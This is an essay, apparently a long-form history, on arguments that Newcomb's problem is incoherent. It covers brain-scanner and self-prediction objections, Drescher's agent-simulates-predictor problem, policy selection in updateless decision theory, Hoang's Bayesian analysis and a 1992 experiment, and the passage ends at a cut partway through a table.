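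The singleton got the shortest treatment in the post, where cousin_it gave God as the example and declined to say more. The commenter Emile pointed out that a god who ran the universe on a computer could pause it, do any calculation and then put the boxes in, which is easy enough to model. The singleton also weakens the verdict on the scanner. The two devices work in the same way, except that no player can build a second singleton. If the contradiction goes away when the player cannot build her own scanner, then it comes from her equipment. Nearly everybody lacks that equipment, so for them a brain-scanning Omega is effectively a singleton.

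### Scanning yourself

The argument against the scanner takes up only a few lines of cousin_it's post. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Omega scans the player and works out a forecast by a definite calculation that always finishes, without running a copy of her.
2. In principle, she can build an identical scanner.
3. Before choosing, she scans herself and reads the forecast.
4. She does the opposite.
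5. Omega's forecast is therefore wrong, although Omega was supposed to be reliable.

The condition that the calculation finishes distinguishes the scanner from the simulator. If a player tried this trick with a simulator, the simulation would contain a player running a simulator, which would contain another, and the calculation would never end. JGWeissman suggested that Omega could avoid this by giving the player an hour, running the simulation for an hour of simulated time, and treating any failure to decide as two-boxing.

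Suppose the player does learn the forecast. She can respond in four ways:

| On learning the forecast, she | Forecasts that would come true | What she wins |
|---|---|---|
| takes one box regardless | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| takes both regardless | "Two" | $1,000 |
| does what Omega forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| does the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or nothing |

An accurate forecast is impossible only if the player does the opposite of whatever is forecast. The player in Newcomb's problem cares only about money, so under both EDT and CDT she takes both boxes whatever the scanner shows, just as she would if both were transparent. Omega correctly forecasts this and leaves the opaque box empty. Giving her a scanner therefore changes EDT's recommendation from one box to two but creates no contradiction.

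A player who learns that the single box is empty can still prove Omega wrong by taking only that box, but gives up $1,000 to do so. cousin_it called earning nothing in this way "an impressive feat considering the circumstances". Crowley recommended the same policy for transparent boxes and said he would take only the big box if and only if it was empty.

Such a player is possible. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) argues that even in a fully deterministic world, somebody could build a device that acts against any prediction revealed to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that if a player does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her, then either the predictor is inaccurate or it doesn't tell her its prediction. A player who goes along with the prediction she hears has a different problem, because the predictor can control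 her by choosing which one to announce.

Omega normally keeps its forecast secret, and Aaronson explains why secrecy matters for predictions in general. If Alice seals her prediction of Bob's behaviour in an envelope, or sends it to him in a code that he cannot read until later, Bob's wish to defy her makes no difference. The scanner is meant to get around this secrecy by letting the player work out the forecast for herself.

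Philosophers had argued about this in the 1960s. Michael Scriven maintained that a person who wanted to avoid prediction could repeat the predictor's calculation and do something else, however much the predictor knew and could compute. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that Scriven's assumptions about computing speed contradict each other. The predictor needs enough time to work out what the player will do, including any calculation she makes, while she needs enough time to finish repeating the predictor's work. Suppose each needs one minute more than the other has. Only one of them can have that extra minute, so the predictor can forecast the player's choice if it has the minute, and she can avoid prediction if she does.

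The argument also proves less than cousin_it thought. It shows that any given scanner will be wrong about some possible player, namely one who owns the same model and does the opposite of what it shows, but not that some player can defeat every predictor. An Omega with a better device could find out what her scanner will show and predict the opposite. Yudkowsky made a related point with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. He wrote that the theorem prevents Omega from predicting all possible computations, but not from predicting humans.

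brianm asked what would happen if the player simply didn't know how the scanner worked. cousin_it answered that her ignorance was beside the point: if anyone could repeat the scan in principle, reality would contain a contradiction. brianm replied that this only showed the scanner couldn't be perfect. One that was right 99.9999999% of the time would pose the same problem, and so would one that failed only when a player turned a copy of it on herself, as long as players couldn't build the copy. This seems to me the right answer. A scanner that would be wrong about a player nobody has ever met can still be right about everyone who plays.

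### Must the player be allowed a scanner?

cousin_it had expected someone to propose banning scanners. The post objects that a ban would limit how rational the player may be, which "wasn't the deal". Vladimir Nesov replied, "Suppose it was." His Omega faced an ordinary human in a controlled room, building no Omegas of her own, and predicted her final decision by whatever means it liked. He thought that only its being usually right was relevant.

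cousin_it answered that the subject would then be approximate rationality, which was less interesting, and offered an approximation: when a hugely powerful agent has a perfect record of telling the truth, believe it and take one box. A perfectly rational player would have to consider every possible construction of Omega and do an enormous calculation for each. Yudkowsky remarked that by this standard no two perfect rationalists could exist in the same universe.

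The rules already forbid the player to look inside the opaque box, and nobody regards that as a limit on her rationality. Using a self-scanner is an indirect way of looking, so forbidding it limits her information but not her ability to reason about what she knows. Nesov was less convincing when he said that the predictor's method "shouldn't concern" her. Another commenter, byrnema, pointed out that the method determines which choice is right, as Mackie's list had already shown.

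Even complete knowledge of the method may not end the argument. Ord considered a deterministic player whose choice Omega calculates in advance, much as a person might with an insect or a computer program. To decide, she has to ask what would happen if she chose otherwise, but in a deterministic world something earlier would have to be different too. She could imagine that a small miracle changes her desires just before the choice, without changing anything earlier. Omega's forecast then stays the same, and she does better with both boxes. Or she could imagine that the difference goes back to before Omega looked at her. The forecast then changes with her choice, and she does better with one box. Ord considered both readings equally valid and thought that one-boxers and two-boxers differ in which reading comes naturally to them.

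CDT uses the first reading because it holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. CDT and its critics therefore still disagree about a concrete Omega whose method is fully specified. cousin_it had claimed that no such case would exist.

### Weak introspection

A commenter called orthonormal tried to fix the scanner. In this version, Omega checks in advance whether a player's plans would make every forecast false, and if so, it doesn't offer her the game. If it can foresee only a probability *p* that she will take one box, it fills the box with probability *p*.

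cousin_it called this a bit of a kludge. The player could find out *p* and then take one box with probability 1 − *p*. She wouldn't need a good copy of Omega to do so. If Omega can work out *p* by examining her, then "any weak attempt at introspection" must tell her a little about *p* too, and every living person would fail the test for admission. This is the strong form of the argument. It needs no machine, and if it works, a reliable mind-reading Omega could never find anyone to play with.

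Suppose a player has a hint that matches Omega's forecast with probability 0.5 + *e*, and she always acts against it. Omega is then right only when the hint is wrong, which has probability 0.5 − *e*. For example, a hint that is right 55% of the time lowers Omega's accuracy to 45%. So if players can have such hints, no predictor can guarantee even 50% accuracy against every strategy.

It is harder to see where the player would get a hint about Omega's forecast. By looking inward, she learns about herself, perhaps that she is leaning towards one box. But Omega forecasts what she will do, and it can take her contrariness into account as well as her leaning. If she always acts against her leanings, Omega should forecast the opposite of whatever leaning it finds. If it identifies her leaning correctly 95% of the time, its forecast is also right 95% of the time, and the leaning she took for a hint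 matches the forecast only 5% of the time.

She might anticipate this and go along with her leaning, but Omega could anticipate that too. JGWeissman described the same regress, in which Omega allows for her detector, the detector corrects for that, and so on. She therefore needs information about the forecast that Omega has failed to allow for, and introspection doesn't automatically supply it.

A player can have real information about *p* without creating a contradiction. JGWeissman noticed that if she reads *p* exactly and takes one box with probability 1 − *p*, Omega still has one consistent estimate, 0.5. More generally, let *f*(*p*) be her probability of taking one box when Omega's estimate is *p*. If *f* is continuous, some estimate is exactly right, because *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1, so it must equal 0 for some *p*.

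She can escape only if her behaviour jumps as *p* changes. For example, if she takes one box whenever *p* is 0.5 or less and both whenever it is more, no estimate is right. But this requires her to read *p* precisely. If her reading is slightly blurred, her probability of one-boxing falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as *p* passes 0.5, and there is a consistent estimate again. The weak introspection that cousin_it appealed to is blurred in this way. Omega may do no better than chance against such a player, but it has no logical reason to turn her away.

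A player who uses her hints only slightly is still easy to predict. Suppose she takes one box with probability 0.99 − 0.05*p*. The consistent estimate is then 0.99/1.05, or about 94.3%, and under orthonormal's rule for filling the box she wins $942,914 on average. If she had ignored the hints and taken one box 99% of the time, she would have won $990,010 on average.

Newcomb's problem also doesn't require Omega to be accurate against every possible strategy. The player needs to know how often Omega is right about people like her. Suppose it is right about 90% of ordinary players, but 1% of all players get a hint of its prediction that is right 55% of the time, and they always do the opposite. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%. If its errors are spread evenly over both choices, EDT switches to two boxes only when accuracy falls below 50.05%, which would require about 89% of players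 to act this way.

A faint hint hardly affects a player who has no policy of defying it. A 55% hint in favour of one-boxing reduces a gap of 0.80 to 0.797, by the formula for partial self-knowledge.

### Knowing the forecast by deciding

In *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (thiagovscoelho, 2026), a more recent argument for impossibility, the player learns the forecast with no scanner or hint, just by making up her mind. The post lists four assumptions:

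1. We know that the predictor is accurate.
2. We know that we will do whatever we think best.
3. We know which choice we think best.
4. We don't know what the predictor forecast.

Any three of these conditions rule out the fourth. If a player knows that one-boxing is best and that she does what is best, she knows that she will take one box. If the predictor is certainly right, she also knows that it predicted this. thiagovscoelho concludes that a true Newcomb problem would need conditions that cannot all hold at once.

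The logic is valid, but the assumptions don't all have to hold at the same time. While the player is deliberating, she doesn't know which choice she will think best. Once she has decided, she can work out the forecast, which the usual story allows as long as she couldn't do so earlier. With a fallible predictor, she can't be certain of the forecast even after deciding. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a player who has settled on one box is 90% confident that the million is there.

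The post does raise a difficulty for one-boxers that Jeffrey had already found, which is that only two-boxing is ratifiable here. So the argument counts against one-boxing, but two-boxing is still coherent.

### Tossing a coin

A player can spoil Omega's accuracy without introspection by letting a fair coin that Omega cannot predict make the choice. Omega will then be right half the time, whatever it forecasts. One commenter on cousin_it's post planned to use a quantum coin-flipper for this reason. If Omega had to beat chance against every player, the coin would be a sufficient objection, and brain scanners would be unnecessary to the argument.

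Nozick had dealt with this in 1969 by having the being leave the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. The rule gives players who want money a good reason not to use a coin, though it doesn't make the coin predictable. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, attributes the rule to Newcomb and points out the drawback that the prize would then depend on how the player decides as well as on which boxes she takes. The entry suggests assuming that Omega can predict coin tosses too.

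How Omega treats randomisers makes a large difference to them. Consider a player who tosses two coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails, so that she takes one box with probability 0.75:

| What Omega does | Chance of a full box | Her average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | 0 | $250 |
| Fills the box with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | $750,250 |
| Foresees how the coins will land | 0.75 | $750,250 |
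| Forecasts whichever act is more likely | 1 | $1,000,250 |

Only the last Omega, which must predict the likelier act, gives her a reason to toss coins. If she takes one box with a probability just above a half, she will always find the million, and her average winnings will be close to $1,000,500. Omega will then be right about her only slightly more than half the time. This is a flaw in that Omega's rule, but exploiting it gains the player less than $500 on average, and any of the other three rules removes it.

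### What defiance is worth

An anonymous commenter on cousin_it's post proposed a way to beat Omega. The player would train a machine-learning program on half of Omega's past predictions and test it on the rest. If the program proved accurate and indicated that Omega expected her to take one box, she would take both. Otherwise she would take one. Another commenter, pjeby, said that somebody would have to pay a lot more than $1,000 for all that trouble.

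pjeby had identified the most that the plan can gain. If it succeeds, it adds $1,000 to a million. Against that, each percentage point off the chance of a full box costs $10,000. So before Omega makes its forecast, being the sort of player who looks for a chance to take both is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a full box by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky thought that Omega would see through such players. Anyone trying to work out what it will do "first" is doing so in order to take both boxes, he wrote, and Omega knows it.

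Always doing the opposite of the forecast is worse than this. When the forecast is two boxes, the player takes one box that is probably empty and leaves $1,000 behind. If she always defies a hint that is right 55% of the time, and her box is full half the time, she averages $500,500. A player who simply takes one box averages $900,000 if Omega is right about such players 90% of the time.

A causal theorist can accept all these figures, since they compare kinds of player before Omega has acted. The figures also show why real players would seldom bother to defy their hints, and so why a predictor could stay accurate even if people knew a little about themselves.

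### Predictors that ask, test or read

Much of the 2009 discussion assumed that a good predictor has to be exotic, and cousin_it's own list has no entry for an ordinary, fallible forecaster. A commenter called smoofra suspected that any scan detailed enough to predict a person would amount to simulating her. SoullessAutomaton replied by predicting that smoofra would choose to stay alive for the next 24 hours, and asked whether that counted as a simulation. Someone else answered that smoofra ought to have an incentive to prove the prediction wrong, which is fair, but in Newcomb's problem the incentive is only $1,000.

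Yudkowsky thought people would be easy to predict in Newcomb's problem because they are so attached to their opinions about it. Arbital uses the same observation to make a forecast from a brain scan seem realistic. In *Is Omega Impossible?*, a commenter quoted an example from LessWrong's wiki, in which a skilled psychologist predicts people's actions with 65% accuracy and starts running Newcomb trials. If that figure holds for both choices, people who take one box win $650,000 on average and people who take both win $351,000. EDT still recommends one box and CDT still recommends two, so the paradox remains even with a very concrete predictor.

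The paradox can disappear when the player knows how the predictor makes its predictions. Another commenter in that thread imagined an Omega that asks people what they will do and believes them. It would probably beat chance, because some people are honest, but the right response is to promise to take one box and then take both. Suppose there are equally many one-boxers and two-boxers, and all the one-boxers tell the truth but only 30% of the two-boxers do. This Omega is right 65% of the time, the same as the psychologist. A player who knows only how often it is right about each choice would expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $701,000 from taking both. A player who also knows the method remembers what she said, so she knows what is in the box. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, and EDT recommends taking both.

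If she learns the method before Omega asks, her answer also causes the box to be full or empty. CDT then recommends saying "one" and afterwards taking both boxes, which earns her $1,001,000.

A different LessWrong commenter described an Omega that bases its forecast on a multiple-choice personality test. The player takes the test without knowing what it is for, then learns that her answers determined the forecast, and may even see the program that scored them. The commenter would take both boxes, on the grounds that an empty box would punish her for her answers and not for her choice. Taking both boxes is correct under CDT regardless, but under EDT it depends on whether she has seen the program. If she has, and she remembers her answers, she can work out the forecast, so her choice gives her no further evidence of it. If she knows only that Omega used the test, her choice may still be strong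 evidence of the forecast.

The same distinction came up in *Is Omega Impossible?* when one commenter claimed to be able to predict, from Yudkowsky's public writings, that he would take one box. Another objected that if Yudkowsky knew the prediction rested on good evidence, this would screen off his choice, and he should take both. The first replied that the same would be true of Omega, whose evidence is also good. But a player can know that a predictor has good evidence without knowing which choice that evidence supports. Yudkowsky could work out the prediction from what he had published about Newcomb's problem, but a player who had published nothing about it could not.

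## 2010 to 2020: players who can compute the prediction

A player could compute the prediction if she had the predictor's program and a fast enough computer. In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher devised "agent simulates predictor", a problem about such a player. In a comment on *Example decision theory problem*, a 2011 LessWrong post, he said he had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

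Drescher's player is itself a program, and it can run the predictor's code from start to finish. The predictor doesn't run the player's code in detail. It relies on a general understanding of which decision theory the player follows and how much the player can compute. The outcome follows in five steps:

1. The player runs the predictor's code and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast is now a mathematical fact about what a program outputs. The player gives it probability 1, whichever choice it imagines making.
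3. Two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, whatever the forecast is, so the player takes both.
4. The predictor works through steps 1 to 3 in outline and concludes that such a player will take both.
5. It leaves the opaque box empty. The player's simulation correctly showed this, and the player gets $1,000.

The gap is zero from step 1 onwards, so EDT recommends both boxes, as CDT does anyway. A slower program that followed EDT and trusted the predictor would have taken one box and received $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the player with the extra computing power received.

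Drescher posed the problem as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong. A UDT agent chooses the response to its observations that would have looked best before it observed anything. When it sees a million dollars in a transparent box, it leaves the $1,000 behind, as an FDT agent does. But Drescher's player calculates the forecast instead of observing it, and the early versions of UDT gave an agent no way to set aside what it had calculated.

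One commenter on the 2011 post thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees two-boxing and yet behaves the same way whatever the player does. These are compatible, because the predictor runs only once and its output matches what the player actually does. The player never takes one box, so what they would have won by doing so is hypothetical. The scanner argument of 2009 required a player who defied the forecast, whereas the player in the 2011 problem only wants money.

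Another commenter applied the same reasoning to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI could work out whether the box was full, so it would take both boxes and end up with $1,000.

### More time or stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) contains a formal model in which player and predictor both search for mathematical proofs. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The model has two cases:

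| | Player trusts predictor | Player simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Stronger axioms, limited search | Weaker axioms, unlimited search |
| Predictor | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | Stronger axioms, limited search |
| Player takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Player wins | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In both cases the player looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the player will take one box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

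A player with the stronger axioms can prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the player one-boxes. It therefore proves that one-boxing leads to the million. It can't prove that either act leads to anything better, so it takes one box.

In the other case, the player's unlimited search finds the prediction. If the opaque box is full, the player proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best result the player can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The player takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this quickly because it has stronger axioms.

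So the player does well when it can show that the predictor is reliable but can't work out what the predictor forecast. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two cases after replacing the limited searches with halting oracles, hypothetical devices that determine whether a program will ever stop. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular cap on proof length.

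A commenter on the 2015 post suggested that the losing player may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't imply that the predictor's reasoning is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that this player proves one-boxing yields nothing and never proves that it yields the million.

### Settling the policy first

The player could avoid the loss by choosing a policy before it runs the predictor's code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, counted policy selection as one of two recent insights into decision theory. If the predictor is always right about policies, a player gets $1,000,000 with the policy "take one box whatever I calculate" and $1,000 with "calculate, then take both".

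*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, by the LessWrong user abramdemski (2017), turned this into a definite procedure. The player uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The player first runs the inductor briefly and chooses a policy based on its rough early beliefs. The player then runs it for much longer and applies the policy to what it has learned.

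Suppose the player can run for 1,000,000 steps and the predictor for 1,000. One rule abramdemski mentions is to choose the policy after a number of steps equal to the logarithm of the player's total, about 20 here (in base 2). The player hasn't worked out the forecast by then, but expects it to match whichever policy it chooses, so it chooses one-boxing. The predictor has time to repeat those 20 steps, sees the policy and fills the box. By the millionth step the player knows that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and leaves the $1,000.

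The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. If it fills the opaque box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the player will take only that box, the player can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the amount in the opaque box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the player does best by always taking only that box.

In his review of functional decision theory, Schwarz grants that one-boxers usually end up richer when both boxes are transparent, but he still thinks they choose irrationally, because each could have had $1,000 more. By that standard, Drescher's player makes no mistake at step 3.

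If a programmer has to write the player, even CDT recommends writing a program that takes one box, because the code exists before the forecast and helps to cause it. Policy selection is therefore good advice for the programmer on either theory. As with transparent boxes, it is disputed whether a program that has already computed the forecast has any reason to leave $1,000 behind.

### How long to think before committing

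In the example, 20 steps is very little thought on which to base a policy. In a 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, abramdemski acknowledged that logical inductors have almost no guarantee about the quality of their early beliefs. A player that commits too early may therefore choose a foolish policy, but one that waits too long will have computed the forecast, after which taking both boxes looks better. In 2017 he had already called the method "just a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines when to stop.

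The 2019 post distinguishes three versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 picks the best single action for what the player has observed, judged by the beliefs the player started with. UDT 1.1 uses those same beliefs to pick the best complete policy, then follows it. UDT 2 chooses among programs and also decides how long to think before choosing. This seems to remove the arbitrary deadline, but the player still has to decide how long to think using poor early beliefs. Those beliefs must at least be good enough for the player to recognise how poor they are.

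Readers of the 2017 post proposed other ways round the deadline. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the player could look for problems of this kind at the beginning and decide as soon as it found one. abramdemski replied that the player's earliest beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage, in which the player uses an early set of beliefs to choose how it will use a later set to choose the policy. Martín Soto answered that adding stages leaves the same trade-off, because the player must still learn enough to choose sensibly without learning the forecast.

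In a variant of Drescher's problem, someone encrypts the rules of the game, and the only key is a complete simulation of the predictor. The player therefore already knows the forecast by the time it learns that it is in a Newcomb problem. An early commitment can help only if it covers problems that the player hasn't yet heard of. For example, the player could commit to the rule "if I ever find that a predictor has rewarded one-boxers, I will take one box".

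Policy selection also works less well when both parties use it. Newcomb's predictor has no aims of its own and only responds to the player, but two UDT players who meet would each like to commit first and leave the other to adapt. The 2019 post describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each must choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action, and has less time to think. This is a serious limitation because Drescher's problem grew out of dilemmas with two players, although it doesn't affect the standard game with boxes.

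### Whether the player has a fair complaint

Yudkowsky and Soares regard Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends only on what the player decides and not on how. A contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion from 2018, doubted that Drescher's problem passes this test, since the predictor can follow some ways of deciding but not others. Four possible players show where the complaint is justified, if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't reach a conclusion:

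| Player | Forecast | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the forecast, then takes both | "Two" | $1,000 |
| Settles on one box early and never computes the forecast | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| Settles on one box early, computes the forecast and keeps to its policy | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box at the end of a calculation too long for the predictor to follow | None | $0 |

The last player makes the same choice as the two above it and gets nothing, so the payoff depends on more than the choice. But the player in Drescher's story is the first one, which loses the million because it takes both boxes, as it would against any good predictor. Computing the forecast doesn't hurt the third player.

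Participants in the 2018 discussion disagreed about whether fairness matters. One said that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and that Drescher's problem does this for bargaining. The original poster replied that real life can be unfair, and that being too clever sometimes gives other people a reason to exclude you. Another participant imagined a long series of such games in which the predictor is a logical inductor that learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever code produced it. The last player in the table would then find the box full, but only after some rounds in which it was empty.

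### Announced predictions and hidden ones

A player who runs the predictor's code learns as much as if the predictor had announced its forecast. Drescher's player uses this knowledge to get an extra $1,000, but a player with other aims could use it to prove the predictor wrong.

The essay *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* (2025) tells such a story from the predictor's side. The predictor, an AI with a perfect record, learns from a brain scan that its next subject hates AI, has put spyware on its computer, and will do the opposite of whatever it forecasts. It first considers forecasting two boxes, so that he takes only the empty one and gets nothing. But its programming requires it to give its best prediction, and it knows that either forecast would be wrong.

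Hiding the forecast, as in Aaronson's sealed envelope, avoids this problem because the player can't defy a forecast he never learns. The predictor could even be right about the man with the spyware if it kept a second forecast secret. For example, it could let him see the word "one" and write "two" on a sheet of paper in a locked drawer. He would then take both boxes, and the hidden forecast would be correct.

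### Three models of a predictor

Much of the disagreement about what a predictor can know comes from leaving its powers vague. *How to formalize predictors*, a LessWrong post that readers were citing by July 2018, compares three precise models by asking what each predictor would know about a player who decides by tossing a coin:

- **Odds:** it knows the probability that the player will take one box.
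- **Sampling:** it makes its own random draw with the same probability as the player's.
- **Matching:** its forecast always agrees with how the player's coin lands.

The post favours sampling. A predictor that knows the exact odds can leave the player with no best strategy. Suppose it fills the box unless the player is certain to take both. A player who takes both with probability 0.999 averages $1,000,999, and raising the probability to 0.9999 adds 90 cents. The player can always gain a little more by moving closer to certainty, but at certainty the winnings drop to $1,000. A reader answered that a decision theory need only rank the available strategies, and that some problems may have no best one.

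Matching requires the predictor to foresee the outcome of every coin toss or other random device that the player might use. Another reader suggested that the right model depends on the predictor, because one that only reads minds would know the odds before the toss, while one that had already watched the whole history of the universe would know the result.

If the predictor works by sampling the player's choice, the problem is equivalent to one in which the player chooses twice without knowing which choice fills the box and which collects the money. This is a game for one player and gives the same formula as a single simulated copy, so the best strategy is always to take one box. With transparent boxes, the predictor samples what the player would do on seeing both full. It can also draw many samples to estimate the player's odds of making each choice, without having to know them exactly.

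Sampling leads to one-boxing only if the player is choosing which odds to adopt. Suppose she already knows that she is 75% likely to take one box. Her draw and the predictor's are independent once those odds are fixed, so the chance of a full box is 75% whichever act she performs. Taking one box has an expected value of $750,000 and taking both has an expected value of $751,000, so EDT recommends taking both. If she doesn't know her own odds, however, her act is evidence about them, and so about the predictor's draw.

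### A predictor with all the player's data and more

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculated how strong that evidence is. He separates the part of the player that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part has to estimate what the decision-making part will do, and an outsider with more information might estimate it better.

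Hoang's predictor works out a probability *ω* that the player will take one box, then tosses a biased coin that fills the box with that probability. His theorem has four assumptions:

1. The player isn't certain what she will do. Her own probability of taking one box, *p*, is neither 0 nor 1.
2. The predictor follows Bayes's rule and started with the same prior beliefs as she did.
3. It has all her data and possibly more.
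4. She believes the second and third assumptions.

If she learned *ω*, she would adopt it as her own probability, because the predictor has reasoned as she would from everything she knows and more. So *p* must be the average of the values that she thinks *ω* might have. Let *σ*² be their variance, which measures how widely those values spread around *p*. Then:

- chance of a full box if she takes one: *p* + *σ*²/*p*
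- chance of a full box if she takes both: *p* − *σ*²/(1 − *p*)
- gap: *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*))

Hoang proves that she should prefer one box if and only if this last ratio reaches the usual threshold, the small prize divided by the large one. He compares expected winnings conditional on each act, so the theorem concerns EDT, while CDT still recommends both boxes.

The denominator, *p*(1 − *p*), measures her uncertainty about her own choice. The ratio is the share of that uncertainty which she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor's estimate is equally likely to have either of two values, the results are:

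| Possible values of *ω* | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | $520,000 | $481,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.64 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.96 | $980,200 | $20,800 |

The predictor needs to know only a little more than the player. EDT switches to one-boxing once the extra data would move the predictor's estimate about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. Hoang proves that further data never reduces the variance of that estimate, so a better-informed predictor never weakens the case for one-boxing.

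Hoang writes that the more the player knows about her decision procedure, the more she will tend to prefer two boxes. This is true of knowledge that the predictor also relies on, but confidence about her choice is not enough. Suppose she is 99% sure she will take one box, and expects the predictor's data to remove half of the remaining uncertainty. The gap is 0.5, with one box worth $995,000 and both worth $496,000. Suppose instead that she starts out 50% sure, when the predictor's estimate could be either 10% or 90%, and then learns everything the predictor knows. If the estimate turns out to be 90%, she is only 90% sure of her choice, but her gap is zero because the predictor knows nothing more about her than she does. One box is then worth $900,000 and both are worth $901,000.

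The formula also depends on the coin toss. Suppose the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. If it tosses the coin, the gap is about 0.06 and EDT recommends taking one box. If it instead fills the box whenever its estimate is above 50%, the box is certain to be full, so the gap is zero and EDT recommends taking both. The predictor knows the same amount about her in both cases.

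Another theorem in the paper describes a predictor that knows how likely the player thinks she is to choose each of ten boxes. It puts a prize in a box that she thinks she has at most a 10% chance of choosing. This predictor does to the player what the man with the spyware did to his predictor. She can work out which box has the prize, yet she must be at least 90% sure that she will choose another. If she had expected to choose the prize box, the predictor would have put the prize elsewhere. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee that, in every problem, its user will make the choice her beliefs recommend.

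The assumption that the predictor has all the player's data is strong, since people usually remember things that no observer has recorded. Hoang expects the same pattern when each side knows something the other doesn't, but leaves the proof open. If the player has all the predictor's data, she can work out *ω* herself, and EDT recommends both boxes as long as the coin toss is independent of her choice.

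Drescher's player is in a similar position, but its advantage is computing power rather than data. Hoang's theorem doesn't cover differences in computing power, because it assumes both sides draw every conclusion their data support. As he notes, a player may know her own decision procedure and all its inputs and still be unable to tell what it will choose without running it.

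## 2018 to 2026: calculating how much knowledge is too much

Hoang's predictor has all the player's data, but most real players know things about themselves that could make them doubt whether a predictor's record applies to them. By 2018, philosophers on both sides of the dispute had added conditions to the definition of Newcomb's problem to rule out this doubt.

Ahmed wrote in 2014 that nobody who faces the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who ever faces it. Joyce included a similar requirement in the five conditions he published in 2018, and José Luis Bermúdez published a compatible list the same year. Neal's condition is much the same. He requires that nothing the player knows shift her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, though he allows a small tolerance for real cases.

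Bermúdez doubted that any real situation meets such conditions. Ahmed had already called the 90% version a "science-fictional situation that never has faced and never will face any real person". Bermúdez ended his paper by challenging those who think the problem should make us rethink EDT. He asked them to describe one decision in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities the problem requires.

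EDT can recommend one box even when the player fails the condition on knowledge. Suppose the record shows 90% accuracy, but a player who thinks she is unusual gives the predictor only a 60% chance of being right about her, whichever choice she makes. She fails the condition because she doesn't apply the 90% figure to herself. But 60% is well above the 50.05% cut-off, so EDT still recommends one box.

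### An experiment with forty people

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had come close to staging a real case in 1992. After asking 40 people several dozen questions about the prisoner's dilemma, their main subject, they offered each person a last chance to collect points. They said that a program from MIT had analysed the person's earlier answers and predicted her choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 or nothing. They also told participants that 92% of the people who chose only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who chose both.

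On those figures the gap is 0.75. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box whenever the gap is more than 20/250, or 0.08, so it recommends one box here, with an expected value of 230 points against 62.5 for both. Of the participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both.

There was no such program. Neal gives several other reasons why this was not a proper Newcomb problem. The stakes were about a dollar, so people may have cared about something besides the money. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to think. It is also unclear whether the participants had good reason to apply the claimed success rates to themselves. Ahmed suggested that they thought the program detected their first inclinations. If so, the tickle defence applies, and under EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think that they believed this.

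He also objects that the claimed accuracy was 92% for one choice and 83% for the other, a fault he calls minor. This doesn't affect EDT's recommendation, which depends only on the gap. The small stakes are a more serious problem, since curiosity about the program could easily outweigh a few points.

Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They had picked the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. But with these prizes, a real program would need to be right only a little more than 54% of the time for EDT and CDT to disagree.

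### A predictor that sorts people

Neal answers Bermúdez with a predictor that sorts people into categories and knows how often people in each category take one box. The categories could combine ordinary facts, such as whether somebody was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Some of these facts may have no effect on the choice, since they only need to correlate with it.

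In his worked example there are two categories. For every 1,000 players, the numbers are:

| | Players | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
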